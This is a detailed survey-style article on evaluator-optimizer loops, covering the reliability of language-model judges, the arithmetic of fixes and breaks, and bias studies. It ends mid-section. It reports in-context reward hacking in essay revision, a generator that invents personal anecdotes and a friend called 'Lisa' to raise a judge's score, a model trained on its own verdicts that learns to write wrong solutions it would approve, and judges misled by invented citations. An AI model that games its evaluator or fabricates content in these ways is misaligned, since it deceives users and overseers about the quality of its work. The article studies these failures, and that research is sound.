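# Evaluator-optimizer loops: when a language-model judge's scores can be trusted to guide revision

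## How a model judge drives revision, and what would make its score trustworthy

In an evaluator-optimizer loop, one large language model, the generator, writes an answer, and a second, the judge, scores and criticises it. The generator then rewrites the answer using that criticism, and the process repeats until the score is high enough or the allowed rounds run out. The same model can fill both roles under different instructions. Developers use such loops for translation, code, technical documentation, letters to customers and research that takes several searches.

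The extra rounds take time and money, and they are worthwhile only if the judge's score follows the quality of the answer. But the judge is a language model too, and it can raise a score because a sentence sounds confident as well as because it is true.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an online shop uses an evaluator-optimizer loop to answer its customers. Its refund policy has three rules: customers get a full refund for unopened goods returned within 30 days, they get store credit for opened goods returned within 30 days, and they cannot return sale goods. A customer who bought headphones at full price three weeks ago and has opened the box asks whether she can have her money back. Under the policy, she can get store credit but not a refund.

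1. The generator reads the question and the policy and drafts a reply: "Yes, you are within the 30 days, so we will refund you in full."
2. The judge compares the draft with a rubric, the written criteria in its instructions. Here the rubric might ask whether the reply answers the question, agrees with the policy and stays polite.
3. The judge sends back a report, which can hold a score, a list of defects or a paragraph of criticism. This one gives 4 out of 10 and adds that opened goods earn store credit, not cash.
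4. The generator rewrites the reply to offer store credit.
5. The judge gives the new reply 9. The shop has set its threshold at 8, so the loop ends and the customer gets her answer. Had the score stayed low, the loop would have gone on until it used up its revision budget, the maximum number of rounds.

Implementations differ in what they pass to the generator and when they stop. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), sample code from the company that makes the Claude models, has the judge return "PASS", "NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT" or "FAIL" with written feedback. The generator receives all its earlier attempts and the latest feedback, and the loop runs until a "PASS", with no limit on the number of revisions. In the example run, the generator must write a small data structure that reports its smallest item in constant time. The judge called the first draft's core algorithm correct but sent the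 draft back for missing error handling, type hints and documentation. Its instructions allow a pass only when it has no further suggestions, and a language model told to criticise seldom runs out of suggestions. The loop can therefore keep revising a program that already works, which is fine as long as the revisions don't damage it.

### Where the pattern comes from

Three papers from 2023 set out most of the design. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model draft, criticise and rewrite its output for up to four rounds on seven tasks. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, although GPT-4 was also the rater (the paper reports a 71% correlation between its choices and people's). On maths problems, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The loop helped little there because the models had trouble spotting errors, and ChatGPT's feedback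 was "everything looks good" for 94% of maths answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths rose above five points.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model turns the score into written advice, which the actor keeps in memory for its next try. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) added tools, so that the model runs a web search or executes code before it criticises its answer. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised ChatGPT's F1, a measure of overlap with reference answers, from 64.3 to 74.9. When the model had to write its own "evidence" in place of the search results, it reached only 67.3. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the work that followed, similarly found that self-correction works where reliable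 outside feedback exists, and that no earlier study had shown it working on general tasks with feedback from a merely prompted model.

The name "evaluator-optimizer" comes from Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*, which gives two signs that a task suits the loop. Responses should get demonstrably better when a human articulates feedback, and a language model should be able to give such feedback itself. The first sign shows whether the generator can use good criticism, and it makes sense to ask whether the judge can supply that criticism only if the generator can use it. The sample code, published the same month, blurs this distinction a little by leaving the human out of the first sign. Neither sign covers what revision does to answers that were already right. Anthropic's later *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* partly fills this gap by advising readers to add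 the loop only when they can measure the improvement.

### Three jobs for one score

An evaluator-optimizer loop can use a judge's score to choose among drafts, to direct the generator's revisions, or to determine when to stop. A judge can be good at one of these and bad at another.

To choose the best draft, a judge only needs to rank the drafts correctly. If the generator writes four replies about the headphones and the judge gives each of them two points too many, the best reply still wins. Errors do harm when they favour one draft for reasons unrelated to its content, such as its position in the list. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had Llama 3.2 write four answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths, and had Qwen 2.5 pick one. The judge picked the first answer 79% of the time. When Reitich shuffled the same answers, it picked the new first answer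 67.5% of the time and the original first answer only 28% of the time. The effect on accuracy depended on the drafts. Shuffling raised accuracy from 46% to 64% on the 28 problems where the original first answer was wrong and a later one was right. It lowered accuracy from 72% to 59% on 81 others, where the answers differed but none was better than the first. These groups are small, and the difference over all 200 problems was five answers, but the judge was still choosing partly by position.

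The judge's written report should guide revision more than its score does, because "4 out of 10" doesn't identify which sentence to change. When Madaan and colleagues tested rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, the results were 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For speeding up code, they were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the benefit of specific feedback varies a lot by task. Each complaint also has to be correct, because the generator will act on it. Suppose the judge reports that the refund reply lacks a return address, but the policy contains no address. This is a false alarm, a defect reported where there is none, and the easiest way for the generator to satisfy the judge is to make an address up. Even when the report is flawless, the generator still has to do the rewriting. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) examines whether models given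 the same draft and the same exact feedback still differ in how they use it.

A loop that stops at a set score needs that score to mean the same thing for every question. An 8 for a refund reply and an 8 for a warranty reply should both mean "good enough to send". Shinn and colleagues encountered this difficulty with two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The model wrote its own unit tests and stopped when its program passed them. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. Of the programs that passed their own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, and the loop stopped without correcting them. The opposite error was more common, as 59% of the MBPP programs that failed their own tests were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this error less harmful because the model may identify a bad test and leave the program alone.

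They also tested the parts of the loop separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. With written reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because the agent had no signal for when to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no reflection it stayed at 60%, and with both it reached 68%. Eight points is only four problems, so the sizes of these differences mean little, but the pattern fits the idea that the signal to stop and the advice on what to change provide separate benefits.

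### Fixes and breaks

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, and the change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before revision, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Wrong answers make up $1-a$ of the total, so fixes add $(1-a)f$. Breaks take away $ab$. The change in accuracy is

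$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ab.$$

Reitich stresses that this is bookkeeping, not a theory, so it holds for any set of answers that someone has checked before and after revision.

Take 100 refund questions with $a = 0.8$, $f = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. The loop fixes 6 of the 20 wrong replies and breaks 8 of the 80 right ones. It ends with 78 right, two points down, although it fixes at three times the rate it breaks. To gain anything it needs

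$$f > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b,$$

which at $a = 0.8$ means a fix rate above 0.4. The multiplier $a/(1-a)$ is 3 when three quarters of the answers start out right and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a loop that breaks more than one right answer in 19 loses ground even if it fixes every wrong one.

This happens with real models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, applied the same decomposition to models that were given the question a second time, with no separate judge. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solution and had it solve the problem again. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and all figures are percentages.

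| Model and task | Right before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Right after | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 78.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 92.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3 | 49.6 | 11.6 | 82.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solution, arithmetic | 83.8 | 39.5 | 27.2 | 67.4 | Reitich |
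| Mistral with Llama 3.2's solution, arithmetic | 34.6 | 80.4 | 5.8 | 85.2 | Reitich |

GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K fixed at more than seven times the rate it broke and still lost a point and a half.

Better generators may face a second handicap. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to fix. It reports that calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes, but only 22% of the mistakes of DeepSeek, a stronger model. If so, $f$ falls as the multiplier rises. Yang and colleagues' measurements support this only in part. GPT-4 Turbo fixed a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo did on GSM8K, but a much larger share on MMLU.

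Prompting doesn't easily solve this problem, because a prompt that raises the fix rate can also raise the break rate. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, its average fix rate over three benchmarks rose from 29% to 49%, and its break rate rose from 9% to 32%. When they told it to trust its answers, both rates fell. A stricter rubric could plausibly create the same tradeoff for a judge.

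If the generator revises only the answers the judge flags, each rate is the product of two others. In a single round, $f$ is the share of wrong answers the judge flags times the share of those the generator repairs, and $b$ is the share of right answers the judge flags by mistake times the share of those the generator spoils. Suppose the judge catches 60% of wrong refund replies and wrongly flags 20% of right ones, and the generator repairs half of the flagged wrong replies and spoils half of the flagged right ones. These rates produce the losing loop above. At this starting accuracy, the loop would break even if the judge caught 20 points more of the wrong replies, for a total of 80%, or if it cut its mistaken flags by five points, to 15%.

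Gou and colleagues tested something close to the limiting case. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, their loop lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-003 from 84.0% to 80.7%. When they revised only the answers they knew to be wrong, so that no right answer could be changed, accuracy rose to 91.0%. If the loop fixed about as many wrong answers in both runs, the ordinary loop must have made right answers wrong on about 10% of the problems. Reitich draws a similar lesson from figures that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. When GPT-4 corrected itself, it fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183, so it must have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. When an answer key was used to keep right answers out of revision, it reached 195.

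How often the generator breaks a correct answer also varies. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt included an extra piece of help from another model, it broke 100. This is one reason to distinguish a judge's accuracy, which is how often its verdict is right, from a loop's accuracy, which also depends on what the generator does with the text it gets. The formula counts single answers. When a system revises many answers to the same question and takes a vote, as in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), revision can break more answers than it fixes without lowering the accuracy of the final vote.

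### What a trustworthy score would be

A score is trustworthy if it rises only when ground truth rises. Ground truth is a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a program, an answer key or expert labels. If the refund reply's score goes from 4 to 9, the reply should have improved by the shop's own rules.

This definition requires more than agreement with people on a fixed set of answers. A judge can pass that test and still mislead in a loop, because each rewrite responds to the judge's criticisms, and if an easy change raises the score without improving the draft, revision is likely to find it. With essays, judges' scores have risen while human ratings stayed flat. A score that never changes would also meet the definition, so a useful judge must detect a fair share of real improvements, and if it decides when to stop, its scores must also be accurate in absolute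 terms. No judge will manage this for every pair of drafts, but experiments can measure how often it fails and in which direction.

One easy revision is to make the answer sound more certain. An answer can be confident, correct or supported without being the other two. It is supported when the source, here the refund policy, backs everything in it. A claim that the source doesn't back is unsupported, even if it is true.

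| Reply to the customer with the opened headphones | Confident | Correct | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are definitely within the 30 days, so we will refund you in full." | yes | no | no |
| "I think it might be store credit and not cash, but I'm not certain." | no | yes | yes |
| "You can have store credit, and it will arrive within two days." (It does, but the policy gives no delivery time.) | yes | yes | no |
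| "You can have store credit but not cash." (The shop changed the rule last week and forgot to update the policy page.) | yes | no | yes |

An answer that sounds cautious can also be wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that told a user its passages did not settle the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range.

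A judge that sees only the reply can tell how confident it sounds but has to guess at the rest from general knowledge. If the judge also sees the policy, it can check whether the policy supports the reply. It still cannot catch the error in the last row of the table, because the policy page is out of date. Someone has to ask the shop to find that error.

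## Essay revision: the judge's score rises while human ratings stall

An essay can't be checked against a written policy, so the only way to find out whether it deserves a judge's high score is to ask people to read it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, paid people to rate every draft that came out of a revision loop. With GPT-3.5 in the loop, the judge's scores climbed and stayed high, while the readers' scores levelled off and then fell. The models are long out of date, so the result is partly of historical interest, but the study's design is still worth following closely.

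### Five rounds on 23 essays

The researchers started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The collection dates from 2019, when students were unlikely to have had help from a language model. In each run, one model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both generator and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on four items: style, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation). It also gave an overall score and written suggestions, and the generator rewrote the essay in response.

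The loop always ran for five rounds. The judge's instructions required suggestions even for a good essay, and the generator's required real edits, so neither role could declare an essay finished.

To get ground-truth ratings, the researchers hired 23 raters, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three raters graded each essay using the same rubric as the judge. No rater saw two drafts from the same run, so raters couldn't reward a draft merely for improving on an earlier one.

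The judge in the loop saw earlier drafts. The researchers let each role see either one or three earlier rounds, which gives four combinations. They ran each combination on 23 essays, for 92 runs per model and 920 revised essays in all.

### What the offline judge isolates

A gap between the judge and the human raters could arise because GPT-3.5 rates model-written prose higher than people do in any setting. To test this, Pan and colleagues added an offline judge, which used the same model and rubric but was given only a single essay, without the dialogue that had produced it. Its scores did not influence later drafts.

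Let $J_t$ be the average score from the judge in the loop after round $t$, $O_t$ the average from the offline judge on the same essays, and $H_t$ the average from the human raters. The gap between the loop's judge and the raters then splits into two parts:

$$J_t - H_t = (J_t - O_t) + (O_t - H_t).$$

The term $O_t - H_t$ is the ordinary disagreement between a model and people who read the same text without seeing the dialogue. The term $J_t - O_t$ is the effect of placing the judge in the loop. Both judges are the same model and score the same essays, so apart from chance, this difference must come from the dialogue in the in-loop judge's context.

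With GPT-3.5, nearly all of the inflation was in $J_t - O_t$. The judge and the raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores rose well above the raters', while the offline judge's scores stayed near the raters'. A team that validated GPT-3.5 in the usual way, by comparing its scores with human scores one essay at a time, would have found it a decent grader but still been misled by its scores in the loop.

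Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking normally refers to training, where a model learns to raise a score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own verdicts and kept earning more reward while its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve. Supplying ground-truth answers for as few as 1% of the training prompts prevented the collapse. In the essay experiment, reward hacking occurred without any training. The same model wrote every draft, and changes to the text in its context were enough to cause the problem.

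The name also covers a slightly different effect. In another 2024 experiment, by Alexander Pan (a different Pan), a loop that rewrote tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the judge wasn't scoring. In the essay experiment, the judge and the raters used the same rubric, but their scores still diverged.

### When the gap appeared

Whether the generator and judge saw the same amount of earlier dialogue mattered more than how much they saw. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings was clear when both saw one earlier round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. This is odd, because one role in those mixed runs saw more dialogue than either role did when both saw one round.

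The researchers hypothesized that as the shared dialogue grows, the opening instructions that distinguish the two roles make up a shrinking share of what each one reads, and the roles drift towards the same misreadings of the rubric. But each combination had only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one combination but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ. The paper calls some of these trends counterintuitive. It makes sense to treat the effect of matched histories as a lead to follow up, not yet as a design rule.

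GPT-4 inflated its scores less. The raters' marks lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but were rising again by the end. Stronger models may be less prone to score inflation, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

With GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric item on which the judge's and the raters' scores kept rising together. On style, depth and detail, the raters saw improvement for one round at most, and in some cases a decline towards the end. A plausible reason is that a grammar mistake is either there or not, while nearly any added sentence can pass for more depth. The judge also gave all its item scores in one reply, which makes it more likely that a general impression will affect several scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of model essay graders, found that scoring each item in a separate call halved this effect.

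### Two runs up close

The paper prints one full run from each model, both from the setting where generator and judge saw three earlier rounds. In the GPT-3.5 run, a student describes learning to lead a school choral speaking team. These are the judge's scores. (The output includes a fifth item, originality, which the published rubric lacks.)

| Draft | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Conventions |
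|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Drafts 2 and 3 are identical. The judge praised draft 2 without suggesting changes, and the generator returned the essay unchanged, though both had been instructed to do otherwise. The judge then repeated its praise, added two requests, and lowered the score by two points for detail and one for depth. The detail score's total rise from the original to draft 5 was also two points.

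One request was for the specific strategies that had won the team over. The generator added two sentences about empathy and leadership philosophy but no strategies, and the detail score rose from 7 to 8. After draft 2, the generator changed only the last paragraph.

The GPT-4 run has better scores but is more worrying, because the scores rose as the generator made up personal anecdotes. The original essay gives general advice about happiness, and the judge's feedback was to add personal anecdotes. The first rewrite added metaphors instead, so the next round of feedback repeated the request. The second rewrite described a lonely semester "during my college years", made easier by a quotation from Seneca, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. That anecdote doesn't fit a college application essay, although the judge's instructions did call the writer a college student. The feedback on this draft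 was that still more anecdotes would help. The next draft added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and every item scored 10.

The student's essay mentions neither the semester nor Lisa. The generator knew nothing else about the student's life, so it could only satisfy the judge by making something up. The raters couldn't have caught this either, because each saw only one draft from the run and the rubric didn't cover whether the events had happened. Their marks are ground truth only for how well an essay reads, so the late rise in GPT-4's human ratings may include some credit for invented details.

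### Shared errors or shared history

Pan and colleagues attribute the inflation to errors that the generator and judge share. If both are the same model, any change that the generator wrongly treats as an improvement will also raise the judge's score. Repeated rounds then push the essay towards text that both overrate.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the offline judge's scores. The offline judge is the same model, so it should make the same mistakes, yet with GPT-3.5 its scores stayed close to the raters'. The shared errors would have to appear only when the judge reads the dialogue. A simpler possibility is that a judge that sees its own request, followed by a draft that responds to it, may be rewarding compliance. Any model might do that, whoever wrote the draft. But this doesn't explain why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the generator saw one.

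The obvious test is to have one model judge another's essays with the full dialogue in view. If the scores were still inflated, the dialogue history would be the cause, but if the inflation disappeared, errors shared by the writer and judge would be a much more likely cause. No run in the experiment paired two different models, so the results don't show whether a second model would have helped.

Later work suggests that changing the judge creates another problem, because judges differ in severity. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents reviewed their own and each other's papers. Every agent received its lowest marks from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code, with an average gap of 2.8 points. These differences in severity outweighed any tendency for agents to favour their own work. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that two judges could correlate equally well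 with human scores and still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores steadier but no more accurate. Calibrating against 30 to 100 essays marked by people did help. Without calibration, a loop that stops at a set score will stop at a different point in the revision if its developer changes the judge.

An alternative is to have the same model review the work in a fresh session, without the history of producing it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7%.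 A single review in that original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the fresh one. The results therefore favor a fresh session only over a repeated review in the original session. The evidence is thin, because Song withdrew some earlier claims after finding that the records of one run could not be verified, and because the experiment measured missed errors rather than inflated scores.

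### Newer loops and their outside checks

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models and human raters. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 48 people each revised four essays, two with feedback from GPT-4.1 and two without. Two English tutors rated 96 of the revised essays without knowing which kind of feedback the writer had received. The tutors' total scores agreed with the model's at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for content, at 0.53, and highest for language use, at 0.73, which fits the earlier finding about grammar.

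This supports using GPT-4.1 to grade revised essays. It is weaker evidence about an unattended loop, because people decided which suggestions to accept and could reject invented details, such as a friend called Lisa.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a revision loop on research papers. They took 100 human-written submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on matching topics. A reviewing agent built on DeepSeek-R1 scored every paper out of 10, and papers below 6 went back for revision guided by its reviews. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers, putting both averages just above the acceptance line.

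Some of this rise would probably have happened without any revision. The papers entered the loop because DeepSeek had scored them low, and if its scores are partly random, the same papers would score higher on average the second time. Li and colleagues report no control in which the agent rescored unrevised papers. However, they did get scores from three other models that had no part in choosing the papers. GPT-4o's score rose from 6.07 to 6.17 and Qwen3's from 6.01 to 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's stayed at 6.10. The average gain across the three was about a third of the gain in DeepSeek's own review scores.

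The only human check on the revisions came from two co-authors. GPT-5 matched the reviewers' complaints to the relevant paragraphs before and after revision, and the co-authors judged whether the revision had dealt with each complaint. They set aside 56 complaints that no rewriting could resolve, such as requests for new experiments, and counted 81 of the remaining 174 as improved, or 47%. (The counts in the appendix leave 194, which would make it 42%.) Nobody looked for paragraphs that had got worse or rated the revised papers as a whole. DeepSeek had predicted the experimental results in the model-written papers without running the experiments, so revision could make those papers clearer but couldn't make their findings true.

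Before revision, people compared whole papers in the 15 pairs where the agent preferred the model-written paper by the widest margin. They chose the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the model-written one in 33%. So the agent and people already disagreed before the loop began, at least in these extreme cases. The agent also raised its scores for papers that a model had merely reworded.

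*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes economics papers from survey data, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both writer and reviewer. Over 12 completed runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 for the first draft to 5.9 for the second and 6.3 for the last. The clarity score rose by 2.1 points, the score for the credibility of the causal argument by 1.4, and the novelty score by 0.3. Zhu and Wang had no outside measure of the finished papers.

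Part of that rise is probably real, because the system runs additional statistical analyses that the reviewer requests between drafts, and robustness checks are useful whoever asks for them. But a reviewer that rewards compliance would produce the same scores. The reviewer most often asked for robustness checks and a clearer explanation of the causal argument, and the scores for those qualities then rose. Revision doesn't always raise scores, either. When the agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* revised their written papers, the scores they gave their own work mostly stayed the same or fell.

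Zhu and Wang acknowledge the circularity and say the remedy is to have people or a different model review the manuscripts. Having three people read the first and last drafts of all 12 runs would take only 72 readings, compared with 2,760 for the revised college essays.

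## How confident wording changes a judge's score

Experiments show that most language-model judges give an answer a lower score when it expresses doubt. In the test that best isolates the effect of wording, most judges also lowered the score for emphatic claims of certainty, though by less than for doubt.

People also use "overconfidence" for two other problems. A scoring rule can reward the generator for guessing, however the guess is worded, and a judge can be too confident in its own verdict on a plainly worded answer. A developer can correct the scoring rule with arithmetic, but has to test the judge on answers of known quality to find the effects of wording and the judge's own overconfidence.

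### Phrases of certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" change a judge's verdict. The researchers took the 20 phrases of each kind that are most common in language models' writing and had GPT-4o add them to existing answers without changing the facts. People then checked that the results read naturally.

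In one part of the benchmark, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and marked the model's answer correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked correct, separately for the 844 that people had marked correct and the 156 they had marked incorrect.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, certain | Right, doubtful | Wrong, plain | Wrong, certain | Wrong, doubtful |
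|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

GPT-4o rejected 19 more of every 100 right answers when they expressed doubt, even though it was given the reference answer. It also accepted fewer wrong answers, so doubtful phrasing seems to push it towards "incorrect" whatever the content. Phrases of certainty also pushed four of the five judges towards "incorrect", but less strongly. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, and accepted slightly more right and wrong answers when they expressed doubt. The size of the effect also depends on who wrote the answer. Doubt lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for right answers from Microsoft's Bing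 chatbot by only 6.6 points.

The other part of the benchmark has 823 pairs of replies to an instruction, one right and one wrong. Judges saw every pair in both orders. These are the percentages of pairs in which they picked the right reply.

| Judge | Both plain | Right certain, wrong plain | Right doubtful, wrong plain | Right doubtful, wrong certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 67.4 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
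| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 90.3 |

Adding a phrase of certainty to a wrong reply lowered its score with all five judges (last two columns), so the judges were not simply rewarding confidence. They preferred plain wording to emphatic, and emphatic to doubtful. Wording affected the stronger judges less. GPT-4o lost at most 5 points to it, while Llama-3-8B lost 30.

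I would be careful with the penalty for certainty, because some of the confident phrases are awkward. One of the benchmark's sample replies reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge could reasonably mark that down as bad English. A generator writing its own confident prose would probably phrase it more smoothly.

Human judges showed no comparable bias. Nine people, three for each version, marked 100 of the question-and-answer items and were right 87.3% of the time with plain wording, 87.3% with certain wording and 87.0% with doubtful wording. A bias like GPT-4o's would have lowered their accuracy by about ten points on such a sample. A bias like Llama-3-70B's would have lowered it by only about one point, which is too small a drop to detect with 100 items.

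Even Llama-3-70B's bias against uncertain wording can determine which of two models it prefers. When it compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's replies 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's replies, that fell to 22.8%.

Because of this bias, a generator in a loop can easily raise its score by sounding more certain. A judge may well score the hesitant but correct reply about the headphones ("I think it might be store credit") below the threshold and ask for a clearer answer. The generator can then pass by deleting the doubt. That does no harm here because the reply was correct, but when the generator has good reason to be unsure, deleting the doubt removes the customer's only warning that the answer may be wrong.

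### Assertive wrong answers and newer judges

EMBER's judges are all from 2024 or earlier. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a harsher test on a later set of judges. They took 351 pairs of replies that people had ranked, made the worse reply assertive, and toned down the better one. The share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The worst result was 68.4%, from Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. Two other specialist judges, Auto-J and Selene, were above 40%.

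This count includes verdicts that would have changed anyway. Across the 12 kinds of bias that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Most of these changes cancel out, so much of the movement looks like noise. The verdicts of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, shifted strongly toward error, changing from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times.

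Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested more recent judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the wrong answer to sound certain ("It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously") and the right one to sound hedged. In a separate set, it instead added invented citations to the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each judge picked the right answer, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned it about the bias being tested.

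| Judge | Assertive wrong answer | The same, with warning | Invented citation | The same, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 71.2 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 |

So assertive wording alone has little effect on a strong recent judge that has already learned the answer. That condition matters because TruthfulQA has been public for years and the judges may have learned its answers. There is also no score for the same pairs before rewriting, so we can't tell how many of gpt-oss-120b's 38 errors the wording caused. The gain from the warning suggests that the wording caused some of them.

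### Invented citations

Invented citations misled judges far more than assertive phrasing did. Gemma 4 did no better than chance against them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Guiming Chen and colleagues that fake references sway human judges as well as model judges.

Part of the explanation is that a citation, unlike an emphatic phrase such as "It is indisputable that", would be a good reason to believe the answer if the cited study existed. A judge that can't look the study up has to guess whether it does. Calling this a bias towards style is therefore a bit misleading, because the judge is missing information. Later sections cover judges that can see the source or search for evidence.

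Some of the test items are also debatable. One question asks what link Wakefield's Lancet paper on autism confirmed. The answer marked wrong describes the link with vaccination that Wakefield claimed, and the answer marked right says there is no such link. A judge could choose the "wrong" answer because it describes what the paper claimed.

Warning the judge beforehand worked better than asking it to reconsider. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong answer 106 times with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and asking the model to reconsider corrected 28. Yin and colleagues found that, when reconsidering, the model typically identified both the fake citation and the false claim but kept its verdict because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly. Even with the warning, Opus chose the answer with the invented citation nearly one time in ten, and *Grounded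 but Not Immune* (2026) lists earlier work in which appeals to authority raised scores despite instructions to ignore them.

This can happen without any attempt to deceive. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that, for judges that read both images and text, ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A generator asked for "more support" may invent a reference, as GPT-4 invented Lisa for the college essay, and that reference may fool the judge in the next round.

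### Rhetoric in peer review

A generator in a loop usually rewrites the text rather than adding one phrase, so confident wording affects the claims, the emphasis and the choice of what to mention first. Li, Wang and colleagues measured how this affects the scores of whole research papers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026).

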